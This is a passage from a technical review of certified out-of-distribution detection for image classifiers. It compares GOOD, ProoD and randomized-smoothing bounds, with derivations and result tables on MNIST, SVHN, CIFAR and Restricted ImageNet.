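The two terms pull in opposite directions, as the small network shows. Suppose it has one training outlier, (0.5, 0.5), and one labelled point, (1, 0), which belongs to class 1. Suppose also that training can change only the weight v of h₁ and h₃ in f₁, which starts at 2. The difference f₁ − f₂ is v at the labelled point, and its bound around the outlier is 0.4v. With κ = 1, the total loss is

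log(1 + e^(−v)) + log( (0.4v)²/2 + 1 ),

which has its minimum near v = 1.42. The ceiling around the outlier falls from 0.69 to 0.64, but the confidence on the labelled point also falls, from 0.88 to 0.80.

Lowering v does not improve the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and the labelled point scores above the ceiling for any positive v. To raise the guaranteed AUC on real data, training has to change the hidden layers so that the bounds around outliers shrink by more than the logit differences on labelled images.

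### A slow start

If training applies the full outlier loss from the beginning, the network collapses to equal probabilities for every input and does not recover. This is plausible because the collapsed network has a much lower total loss than a good classifier with loose bounds. With ten classes, the collapsed network has an outlier loss of exactly 0 and a classification loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, while the good classifier's outlier loss alone is 13 at a = 1,000.

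Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid the collapse by increasing both ε and κ gradually. For MNIST, they train for 420 epochs, or passes through the labelled data. The first two epochs use only the classification loss. κ then rises to its final value of 0.3 over the next 100 epochs, while ε starts rising at epoch 10 and reaches 0.3 at epoch 130. A larger κ made training unstable without improving the results.

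Training on SVHN and CIFAR-10 needs a longer schedule of 900 epochs. It starts from a trained network that already has low confidence on unaltered outliers. The radius reaches its final value at epoch 204 and κ reaches 1 at epoch 298, so about two thirds of the training uses the full loss.

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose these settings mainly to keep training stable. Another reviewer of their paper objected that so many settings would make GOOD hard to apply to a real problem. Meinke and colleagues, the same three researchers who developed GOOD, later described it as hard to train.

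### Leaving out the hardest outliers

The objective requires low confidence throughout the ball around every training outlier, which is inappropriate for some of the images in 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but the collection still contains other photographs of objects from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A low upper bound on confidence around a photograph of a dog requires low confidence on everything that looks like it, including the dogs the classifier is supposed to recognise. When the network cannot distinguish these outliers from in-distribution images, it can reduce the outlier loss only by lowering its confidence on both.

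Their solution is quantile training, written GOOD_Q, which demands a certificate for only Q percent of the outliers. Each training batch has 128 labelled images and 128 outliers, and for each batch the method

1. computes the certified loss L(z; ε) of every outlier z,
2. sorts the outliers from the lowest loss to the highest,
3. applies the certified loss to the first Q percent, and
4. applies the clean loss L(z; 0) to the rest.

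With a radius of zero, the ball contains only the outlier itself and the interval bounds are exact, so the clean loss, a variant of outlier exposure, depends on the actual gap between the largest and smallest logits. In a GOOD₆₀ batch, 76 outliers get the certified loss and 52 get the clean loss. GOOD₁₀₀ uses the certified loss for every outlier, and GOOD₀ uses it for none.

The sorting uses no labels, but it still sets aside many of the right images. In a sample batch near the end of CIFAR-10 training, the images above the cut included some with objects from CIFAR-10 classes. The harder images tended to be darker ones for MNIST and ones with few objects for SVHN.

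However, Q is fixed in advance and may not match the share of mislabelled outliers. If only 5% of a batch showed CIFAR-10 objects, GOOD₈₀ would also stop training for certificates on another 15% of the batch, which are true outliers with loose bounds. The dog images above the cut still get the clean loss, which pushes the network somewhat to lower its confidence on dogs.

### The experiment

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. The networks have five convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers for MNIST and three for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The training outliers were 50 million images from the Tiny Images dataset, so the network typically saw each one only once. The competing detectors used the same outliers, and no settings were tuned for individual test sets.

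The test outliers came from datasets not used in training. The network was therefore never trained to have low upper bounds on its confidence for these kinds of image, and the method does not guarantee that the certificates will be useful for them. One reviewer of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper called it a somewhat remarkable empirical fact that the guarantees carry over.

They measured the adversarial AUC with Auto-PGD, a gradient-based attack that adjusts its own step size, using 500 steps and five restarts. They also tested each network on altered images found by attacking the others. The table gives the results in percent for one set of outliers per classifier.

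| Classifier and outliers | Detector | Accuracy | AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 outliers, ε = 0.03 | OE | 95.5 | 100.0 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| | ACET | 96.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| | GOOD₁₀₀ | 96.3 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 outliers, ε = 0.01 | OE | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| | ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| | GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
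| | GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| MNIST, handwritten letters, ε = 0.3 | OE | 99.4 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 0.0 |
| | ACET | 99.4 | 95.9 | 61.5 | 0.0 |
| | GOOD₁₀₀ | 98.7 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |

GOOD's clearest success is on house numbers. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.03 can reduce the AUC of GOOD₁₀₀ from 99.6% to no lower than 97.3%. The average ceiling on confidence for the CIFAR-100 outliers is 16.7%, compared with an average confidence of 91.5% on house numbers. The guarantee is much weaker for smooth noise (random images blurred until only soft shapes remain), where the GAUC is 73.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that the network may respond similarly to house numbers and blurred noise because both are smooth.

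On CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ has a worst-case AUC of at least 42.3%, while OE's is at most 11.0%, so GOOD₈₀ is provably more robust than OE on these outliers. ACET withstood the attack better than GOOD₈₀, but there is no such proof for it. Interval bounds give ACET a positive GAUC only when the radius is reduced to about a millionth.

The chimpanzee's ceiling of 22.7% is far better than GOOD₈₀'s mean ceiling of 64.4% on CIFAR-100 images. That mean is about the same as the model's mean confidence of 64.1% on CIFAR-10 images, which explains why the GAUC is below one half.

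Testing on a new kind of outlier accounts for less than half of that weakness. GOOD₈₀ has a GAUC of 55.9% on tiny images held out from training, which is already 44 points short of a perfect score, and its GAUC on CIFAR-100 is about 14 points lower still. For SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ does about equally well on both, with 96.8% on the held-out tiny images and 97.3% on CIFAR-100.

Clean and certified detection can diverge widely, as they do on letters. GOOD₁₀₀ was not trained on letters, yet its clean AUC of 99.0% was the best result Bitterwolf and colleagues knew of at the time. Its mean confidence on letters is 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for OE, and is highest on "i" and "l", which often look like a 1. But the mean certified upper bound on its confidence is 99.2%, higher than its mean confidence on digits, so it has almost no certified detection of letters.

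The failure seems to concern handwriting rather than letters in general. The GAUC is 1.8% on Omniglot, a set of hand-drawn characters from many alphabets, but 99.3% on notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts. Some handwritten letters are indistinguishable from digits, so no detector could give them a low ceiling and still accept the digits, but this cannot explain a mean ceiling of 99.2%. A radius of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by almost a third of its range, and the attack reduced the AUC to 53.8%, so at least part of the problem is real vulnerability rather than loose bounds.

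Bitterwolf and colleagues also computed certificates for larger balls than they used in training. At twice the training radius, GOOD₁₀₀ for SVHN still has a GAUC of 80.6% on CIFAR-100. At three times the training radius, the GAUC of GOOD₈₀ for CIFAR-10 falls from 42.3% to 32.6%. Its AAUC at that radius is 36.0%, slightly higher than ACET's 34.5%, although ACET was well ahead at the training radius.

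### The price of a stronger guarantee

For CIFAR-10, raising Q improves the guaranteed AUC but lowers the clean AUC. The table shows this trade-off with CIFAR-100 as outliers, using the AUCs and average confidences that Bitterwolf and colleagues report, in percent.

| Detector | Accuracy | Clean AUC | GAUC | Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 | Mean ceiling on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₀ | 89.8 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
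| GOOD₂₀ | 88.5 | 90.3 | 11.8 | 78.9 | 91.4 |
| GOOD₄₀ | 89.5 | 89.6 | 24.8 | 77.1 | 84.7 |
| GOOD₆₀ | 90.2 | 88.6 | 34.9 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| GOOD₉₀ | 90.2 | 81.7 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

Going from GOOD₀ to GOOD₈₀ raises guaranteed AUC by 42.3 points and lowers clean AUC by 7.3. The last step, from GOOD₈₀ to GOOD₁₀₀, raises guaranteed AUC by only 11.9 points and lowers clean AUC by 15.6. GOOD₁₀₀ detects unaltered outliers less well than an ordinarily trained network, which has a clean AUC of 84.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD₈₀ arguably the best compromise.

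The confidences support their explanation. As training demands certificates for more of the outliers, the mean ceiling falls, but confidence on CIFAR-10 images also falls, by more than 30 points in all. In the last step, from GOOD₉₀ to GOOD₁₀₀, mean confidence on unaltered CIFAR-100 images rises from 24.2% to 34.7%, which further narrows the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 confidence.

This conflict is mostly absent on MNIST and SVHN, because few training outliers could be mistaken for a handwritten digit or a house number. On SVHN with CIFAR-100 outliers, GOOD₁₀₀ has a GAUC nearly ten points higher than GOOD₈₀ and a clean AUC only 0.4 points lower. The best Q therefore depends on how much the training outliers overlap with the classes, which a practitioner may not know in advance.

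### "Almost no loss in accuracy"

Bitterwolf and colleagues claim that GOOD provides certified detection "with almost no loss in accuracy". This is correct on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when GOOD is compared with other networks of the same design. GOOD₈₀ labels 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as the ordinarily trained network and 0.6 points less than OE. On SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ is more accurate than the ordinary network, with 96.3% against 95.5%. On MNIST, however, accuracy falls from 99.4% to 98.7%, which more than doubles the number of errors.

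Certifying labels lowers accuracy far more than certifying out-of-distribution detection does. The interval-trained classifiers of Gowal and colleagues reached 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, slightly smaller than GOOD's, and 85.2% on SVHN at a third of GOOD's radius.

Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of what GOOD gives up. It depends only on which class has the highest probability, so an image of a dog is still labelled correctly when the confidence in "dog" falls from 80% to 50%. This is why the accuracies in the table above hardly change while the clean AUC falls by more than 20 points. For a detector that thresholds confidence, losing separation between in- and out-of-distribution inputs matters at least as much as a wrong label.

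The larger objection concerns the baseline. Interval bounds loosen quickly with depth, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used shallow networks for every method they compared. The conference's meta-reviewer asked them to state clearly that they had been unable to train deeper models. Meinke and colleagues reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training of a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network. Replacing that network with GOOD₈₀ raises the number of errors per hundred images from 5 to about 10. Almost all of this increase comes from the shallow architecture rather than the certified loss.

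The 90.1% may also depend on the training outliers. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with the published code but took the outliers from OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, because 80 Million Tiny Images has offensive class labels. Accuracy was 87.4% for GOOD₈₀ and 87.0% for GOOD₁₀₀. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) notes that methods built on outlier exposure rely heavily on the quality of their auxiliary outliers, which may explain the lower accuracy. The schedule may also have been a poor fit for OpenImages, since it was designed for 80 Million Tiny Images.

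## Certifying a separate in-or-out network (ProoD)

Most of GOOD's extra errors come from its shallow architecture, which it needs because interval bounds loosen quickly with depth. ProoD, short for Provable out-of-Distribution detector, avoids this by using two networks. Meinke and colleagues train a small network, the discriminator, only to tell in-distribution images from outliers, and they compute interval bounds for that network alone. An ordinary deep classifier supplies the class labels and needs no bounds.

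### The mixture

The discriminator estimates p(i|x), the probability that the input x is in-distribution (the i stands for "in"). The classifier estimates p(y|x, i), the probability of class y on the assumption that x is in-distribution. If x is an outlier, no class is a better guess than any other, so each one gets 1/K. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

p(y|x) = p(i|x) · p(y|x, i) + (1 − p(i|x)) · 1/K

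The detection score is the largest of these K probabilities. For example, with ten classes, if the discriminator outputs p(i|x) = 0.9 for a photograph of a dog and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, the mixture gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.87. Mixing multiplies all class probabilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, so the predicted label is always the same as the classifier's.

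CCU, the earlier method whose confidence ceilings use a stretched Euclidean distance, already used this mixture. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019), CCU uses Gaussian mixture models, which are sums of bell-shaped curves, to estimate how likely an image is under each of the two distributions. These models are easy to control far from the data, but they are too crude to separate dogs from chimpanzees. ProoD instead trains a neural network to estimate p(i|x) directly.

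The certificate for an outlier z takes two steps. However an attacker alters the image, the classifier cannot give any class a probability above 1. Replacing p(y|z′, i) by 1 in the mixture therefore gives, for every class y and every altered image z′,

p(y|z′) ≤ p(i|z′) + (1 − p(i|z′))/K = (K−1)/K · p(i|z′) + 1/K.

The right-hand side rises with p(i|z′), so it is largest where p(i|z′) is largest:

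confidence(z′) ≤ (K−1)/K · max p(i|z′) + 1/K, with the maximum over all z′ in B(z, ε).

This upper bound no longer depends on the classifier. Suppose there are ten classes and interval bounds prove that p(i|z′) is at most 0.20 throughout the ball around the chimpanzee image. The confidence is then at most 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 = 0.28, even if the attack makes the classifier 100% certain that the chimpanzee is a dog.

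This assumption about the classifier is pessimistic but realistic for ordinary networks. When Meinke and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure, its AUC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers fell from 97.3% to 0.0%.

### Training the discriminator

The discriminator outputs a single number g(x), which a logistic function turns into a probability:

p(i|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

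Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit ḡ(z) on g over the ball around an outlier z. Inserting ḡ(z) into the logistic function gives the certified maximum of p(i|z′). The training loss is

(average of log(1 + e^(−g(x))) over in-distribution images x) + (average of log(1 + e^(ḡ(z))) over training outliers z)

The loss uses in-distribution images unaltered, but for each outlier it uses the upper bound on the discriminator's output over the whole perturbation ball. This matches the guarantee, which covers only attacks on outliers. The discriminator can therefore still react strongly to small changes in an in-distribution image.

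The task is also much simpler than GOOD's. ProoD bounds one number regardless of how many classes there are, while GOOD has to bound the differences between all pairs of logits (90 ordered pairs for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred).

The loss also avoids the vanishing gradient that forced Bitterwolf and colleagues to train on a looser bound. The outlier term in ProoD is −log(1 − p), where p is the certified maximum of p(i|z′), and it keeps growing as p approaches 1. The term is 0.05 at ḡ = −3 and rises to 100 at ḡ = 100, where its slope is practically 1.

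Very large losses can still disrupt the start of training, so Meinke and colleagues raise ε and the weight of the outlier term gradually. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε rises linearly to 0.01 and the weight to 1 over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs. They found the training very stable, whereas GOOD's training sometimes fails. They also report that 100 epochs would have been enough, with slightly weaker results. The discriminator has only five layers besides pooling and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network.

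They also force every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, by writing it as −e^h and training h. The last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so its outputs are never negative and each active neuron lowers g. As an image is scaled up without limit, these outputs eventually change linearly, and at least one grows without limit, except along special directions, which a targeted search failed to find. Then g falls towards −∞, p(i|x) towards 0 and the confidence towards 1/K. Meinke and colleagues saw no harm to accuracy or detection from this constraint.

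### Training the classifier around it

The discriminator's weights now stay fixed, because further training on unaltered images could destroy its bounds. The classifier then trains with the outlier exposure loss, applied to the mixture instead of to its own output, with equal weight on the classification and outlier terms. Meinke and colleagues call this semi-joint training, since only one of the two networks changes. The classifier can adapt to the discriminator because, when p(i|z) is low for an outlier, the mixture is already close to uniform, and lowering the classifier's own confidence there reduces the loss very little. Training can therefore focus more on the outliers that the discriminator misses.

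Separate training (ProoD-S) skips this adaptation. It takes a classifier already trained with outlier exposure and inserts its output into the mixture. Anyone with such a classifier can therefore add certificates by training only a discriminator. Accuracy stays the same because mixing never changes the predicted label.

Separate training gives slightly weaker guarantees than semi-joint training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The difference is larger on Restricted ImageNet, a set of high-resolution photographs of nine types of animal. With flowers as outliers, Meinke and colleagues report a guaranteed AUC of 50.1% for separate training and 57.5% for semi-joint training. For a given discriminator, both versions have the same ceilings on outlier confidence, so the improvement must come from the semi-jointly trained mixture's higher confidence on the animals.

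### The bias shift

The discriminator's loss weights in-distribution images and outliers equally, and it evaluates every outlier under a worst-case perturbation. In effect, the discriminator is trained as if half of all inputs were adversarially perturbed outliers. It therefore tends to output low values of p(i|x), even for in-distribution images.

Low values of p(i|x) keep the upper bounds on confidence low but harm clean detection, because the discriminator alone separates unaltered images poorly, with an AUC of only 72.6% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ ≥ 0 to g after training the discriminator and before training the classifier. This bias shift raises p(i|x) for every input.

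Bayes' rule gives the shift a meaning. If the discriminator were perfect, then

e^(g(x)) = p(i|x) / (1 − p(i|x)) = ( p(x|i) / p(x|o) ) · ( p(i) / p(o) ),

where o stands for "out". The first factor compares how likely the image x is among in-distribution images and among outliers. The second is the prior odds, the ratio of in-distribution inputs to outliers before anyone looks at the image. Adding Δ to g multiplies the odds by e^Δ. Since training assumes prior odds of 1 to 1, Δ = 3 corresponds to about 20 in-distribution inputs for every outlier.

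An operator who knows how common outliers are could choose Δ on this basis. The interpretation is only approximate, because a real discriminator is far from perfect and is trained on attacked outliers rather than typical ones.

The shift makes certificates considerably weaker. For the outlier with a certified p(i|z′) of at most 0.20, the odds are at most 1 to 4. The shift multiplies this bound by e³ ≈ 20, giving about 5 to 1, or a probability of 0.83. With ten classes, the ceiling on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

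A small example shows the benefit of the shift. It uses two photographs of dogs, one unaltered outlier, and the certified upper bound on confidence for another outlier. The bound is calculated with the classifier's confidence set to 1.

| Image | Classifier's confidence | p(i\|x) before the shift | Score with Δ = 0 | Score with Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Dog B | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
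| Unaltered outlier | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Ceiling of an attacked outlier | 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Without the shift, the unaltered outlier scores higher than dog B, which the discriminator wrongly rates as a probable outlier. With Δ = 3, the classifier's output has more weight, and both dogs score well above the unaltered outlier. But the upper bound on the attacked outlier's score, which was below dog A's score without the shift, is now above both dogs' scores. The clean AUC rises from 0.5 to 1, and the guaranteed AUC falls from 0.5 to 0.

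Gradient descent cannot choose Δ, because the classifier's loss is computed only on unaltered images. A larger Δ allows higher confidence on labelled images, which lowers the classification term. The outlier term hardly changes, because the classifier's probabilities on most unaltered outliers are already close to 1/K before mixing. Training would therefore keep raising Δ until p(i|x) was close to 1 everywhere, leaving an ordinary outlier exposure classifier with no guarantees.

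Instead, Meinke and colleagues train seven classifiers on top of the same discriminator, one for each whole-number value of Δ from 0 to 6, and compare them on images from the training out-distribution. Among the classifiers with a better clean AUC than outlier exposure, they pick the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If there are none, they pick the one with the highest clean AUC. They chose Δ = 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet.

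This rule puts clean detection first. A user who cared more about attacks could choose a smaller Δ and accept somewhat worse detection of unaltered outliers.

### Results

The classifiers are a ResNet18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet50 for Restricted ImageNet. The training outliers come from OpenImages for CIFAR and from the remaining ImageNet classes for Restricted ImageNet. The perturbation radius is 0.01 throughout. The table gives Meinke and colleagues' results, in percent, for one set of outliers per classifier.

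| Classifier and outliers | Detector | Accuracy | AUC | GAUC | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN outliers | OE | 94.91 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | GOOD₈₀ | 87.39 | 90.8 | 43.4 | 76.8 |
| | Discriminator alone | – | 72.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| | ProoD-S, Δ = 3 | 94.91 | 97.3 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| | ProoD, Δ = 3 | 94.99 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 outliers | OE | 77.25 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
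| | Discriminator alone | – | 56.1 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| | ProoD-S, Δ = 5 | 77.25 | 77.4 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| | ProoD, Δ = 5 | 77.16 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet, flower outliers | OE | 97.10 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| | Discriminator alone | – | 81.5 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| | ProoD-S, Δ = 4 | 97.10 | 96.9 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| | ProoD, Δ = 4 | 97.25 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 58.0 |

On CIFAR-10, ProoD is as accurate as outlier exposure and better at detecting unaltered house numbers, and its guaranteed AUC on them is 53.3%. This is higher than the AUC of retrained versions of ATOM (24.1%) and ACET (4.6%) under attack. The same holds for two of the three other sets of outliers. On the third, smooth noise, ProoD's guaranteed AUC is 38.2%, lower than the AUC of both ATOM (73.2%) and ACET (40.2%) under attack.

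As far as Meinke and colleagues know, their Restricted ImageNet results were the first worst-case guarantees for outlier detection on high-resolution images. The guaranteed AUC is 67.4% for photographs of aircraft and 65.7% for cars. Flowers were the hardest of the three sets they tested. They attribute this to Restricted ImageNet's animal classes, which include insects sitting on flowers.

Meinke and colleagues are a little generous in describing ProoD's guarantees on CIFAR-10 as comparable to GOOD's, if slightly worse. ProoD does better than GOOD₈₀ on house numbers and nearly as well on CIFAR-100 images, where its guaranteed AUC is 46.1% against GOOD₈₀'s 47.1%. But its guaranteed AUC is lower on photographs of classrooms (58.3% against 70.6%) and on smooth noise (38.2% against 72.9%). The argument for ProoD is that it combines a useful guarantee with an accurate classifier, while GOOD₈₀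 mislabels more than twice as many CIFAR-10 images.

### What mixing gains and costs

In ProoD, either network can keep confidence low when the other fails. The classifier already has low confidence on most unaltered outliers, so the mixture is close to uniform even when the discriminator is wrong. An attack can raise the classifier's confidence, and then only the discriminator limits the score. Meinke and colleagues call this redundancy the key idea of the method.

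With flowers as outliers, mixing raises the clean AUC from the discriminator's 81.5% to 96.9%. It also lowers the guaranteed AUC from 76.8% to 57.5%. This direction is inevitable, as rearranging the mixture shows. Let q(x) be the classifier's confidence, and rescale it to

c(x) = (q(x) − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which is 0 for a uniform guess and 1 for complete certainty. An in-distribution image x then scores above the ceiling of an outlier z exactly when

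p(i|x) · c(x) > max p(i|z′).

Since c(x) is at most 1, this can hold only if p(i|x) is above the outlier's certified maximum. So if ProoD provably ranks a pair correctly, the discriminator alone does too. ProoD's guaranteed AUC therefore cannot exceed the discriminator's, whichever classifier ProoD uses.

The inequality also explains what weakens the guarantee. It assumes a completely certain classifier for the attacked outlier but uses the classifier's actual confidence for the in-distribution image. The bias shift makes the in-distribution image's disadvantage more important because it pushes all values of p(i|x) towards 1, where small differences in c(x) decide the order.

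The guaranteed AUC falls most on CIFAR-100, from 52.1% to 17.3%. The classifier there has to separate a hundred classes and is wrong on almost a quarter of the images, so its confidence is probably low on many others. CIFAR-100 also has the largest shift.

A further experiment in the preprint *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) isolates the effect of the classifier's confidence. It combines the CIFAR-10 discriminator, again with Δ = 3, with a classifier trained to keep its labels under attack. The adversarial AUC against CIFAR-100 images rises from ProoD's usual 46.8% to 75.6%, but the guaranteed AUC falls from 46.1% to 14.3%. The ceilings have not changed, so the new classifier must be less confident on CIFAR-10 images. The certificate assumes that the attack succeeds, so the classifier's resistance to attacks does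 not improve it.

The discriminator is unusually weak on unaltered images for a network that only answers an in-or-out question. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022), such a network detects outliers very well if it shares its training with a classifier. The paper also shows that outlier exposure produces a score that combines p(i|x) with the class probabilities, even though it never trains an explicit discriminator. ProoD cannot easily use shared training, because a certified network needs a different training schedule from an ordinary classifier. Its discriminator is also small and has to minimize a worst-case loss, so its weakness on unaltered images is unsurprising.

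### How far "almost for free" is justified

The paper's title claims that the guarantees come "(almost) for free", and the accuracy results support this well. ProoD's accuracy is within 0.15 percentage points of outlier exposure's on all three datasets in the table, and the separately trained version matches outlier exposure exactly. The preprint also repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment five times, with 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers. Mean accuracy was 95.60% for ProoD and 95.56% for outlier exposure, and mean clean AUCs against CIFAR-100 were 96.0% and 96.1%, respectively.

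The claim holds less well for clean detection on harder tasks. After training on OpenImages, ProoD loses 1.3 points of clean AUC when separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images, and 0.8 points when the two datasets swap roles. With Tiny Images as training outliers, the selection procedure chose Δ = 1 for CIFAR-100, which gave a clean AUC of 80.5% against CIFAR-10, compared with 83.9% for outlier exposure. The loss depends on Δ, and choosing Δ by a comparison on training outliers does not always prevent a loss on new ones.

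ProoD adds a guarantee for someone who already uses outlier exposure, but it requires training and storing a small second network. The discriminator alone is better for someone who needs the strongest guarantee, since ProoD's good clean detection comes with a guaranteed AUC that is 11 to 44 points lower on the main test sets. ProoD's guarantee is also more useful for AUC than for detection at a fixed threshold, because at the usual 95% setting ProoD can prove the rejection of almost no outliers.

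*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which introduces a rival detector, lists three limitations of ProoD: low certified accuracy, reliance on external datasets and the poor scaling of interval bounds. The scaling problem affects only the discriminator, since the classifier can be any size. ProoD does rely on external outliers, as do GOOD and outlier exposure. Its certified accuracy is low by design, because the certificate limits confidence around out-of-distribution images, such as a photograph of a chimpanzee, but a small change to a photograph of a dog can still turn its label into "truck".

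## Smoothing the score with random noise

Interval bounds are useful only for networks trained to suit them, so ProoD certifies its small discriminator and assumes the worst case for its classifier. Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any depth because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and uses their average detection score as the new score. A small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the average cannot change much, even if the original score varies sharply between nearby inputs.

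Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee of this kind for class labels. Their smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet, they certified the correct label for 49% of images against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, when no other certified method was workable on that dataset. A detector uses a score instead of a label, but nearly the same argument gives an upper bound on the score.

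### A ceiling for the averaged score

Let h(x) be a detection score between 0 and 1, such as confidence, and let G be Gaussian noise that adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed score is

H(x) = average of h(x + G) over the noise.

For every change δ whose ℓ2 length is at most ε,

H(x + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(H(x)) + ε/σ ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give a slightly more general form of this bound and credit it to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

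Suppose the noise has σ = 0.12, the attacker can perturb an input by at most ε = 0.10, and an outlier has a smoothed score of 0.20. Then Φ⁻¹(0.20) ≈ −0.84 and ε/σ ≈ 0.83, which sum to about −0.01. The attacker can therefore raise the smoothed score to at most Φ(−0.01) ≈ 0.50.

To prove the bound, imagine an adversary who may choose the function h itself, provided that its values stay between 0 and 1 and its average around x is H(x). The adversary wants the highest possible average around x + δ. Some points z are more likely under the noise around x + δ than under the noise around x, and the ratio of the two probability densities is

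exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Raising h at a point uses some of the fixed average around x and adds to the average around x + δ, and the ratio measures how much the adversary gains per unit used. The best choice is therefore h = 1 where the ratio is highest and h = 0 everywhere else, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The region where h = 1 is a half-space, the set of all points beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

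Only the coordinate along δ matters now. Around x it has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the half-space must have probability H(x), so its boundary is at −σΦ⁻¹(H(x)). Around x + δ the coordinate has mean ‖δ‖, so the half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(H(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ). No other h with the same average around x has a higher average around x + δ, which proves the bound. The half-space function reaches the bound exactly, so a tighter bound needs more information about h than its average.

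### Why low scores keep low ceilings

Certifying a label usually requires the classifier to assign the same class to more than half of the noisy copies. The bound on H needs no majority and holds for any score between 0 and 1. This matters because a good detector gives outliers low scores, and the upper bound is most useful when the score is low.

A cruder, linear bound shows how much the shape of the curve contributes. The slope of H in any direction is the average of h(x + G) · g, divided by σ², where g is the component of the noise in that direction. If h is known only to lie between −1 and 1, this slope is at most √(2/π)/σ, and therefore

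H(x + δ) ≤ H(x) + √(2/π) · ε/σ.

The table compares the two bounds for σ = 0.12 and ε = 0.10.

| Smoothed score H(x) | Ceiling from the curve | Ceiling from the linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | above 1 |

The linear bound is loose partly because it allows for negative scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, half the constant is enough, and the ceiling for a score of 0.20 drops from 0.86 to 0.53. The linear bound still adds the same amount to every score, however. For a score of 0.01, it gives a ceiling of 0.34 even with the smaller constant, five times the ceiling from the curve.

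The range of the score can tighten the ceiling further. With ten classes, confidence is never below 0.1, and Chiang and colleagues' form of the bound allows for any lower limit l and upper limit u:

H(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (H(x) − l)/(u − l) ) + ε/σ ).

With l = 0.1 and u = 1, an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 0.20 has a ceiling of 0.41 instead of 0.50. The improvement requires nothing extra, since it follows from the definition of confidence.

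### Estimating the average

For a deep network, no formula gives H(x) exactly, so in practice one estimates it by averaging the scores of n noisy copies of x. If sampling error puts this average below H(x), the resulting ceiling may be too low and the certificate false.

Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk. For n independent numbers between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than

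√( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

with probability at most α. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this margin is 0.019. A sample average of 0.20 therefore becomes an upper estimate of 0.219, and the ceiling rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

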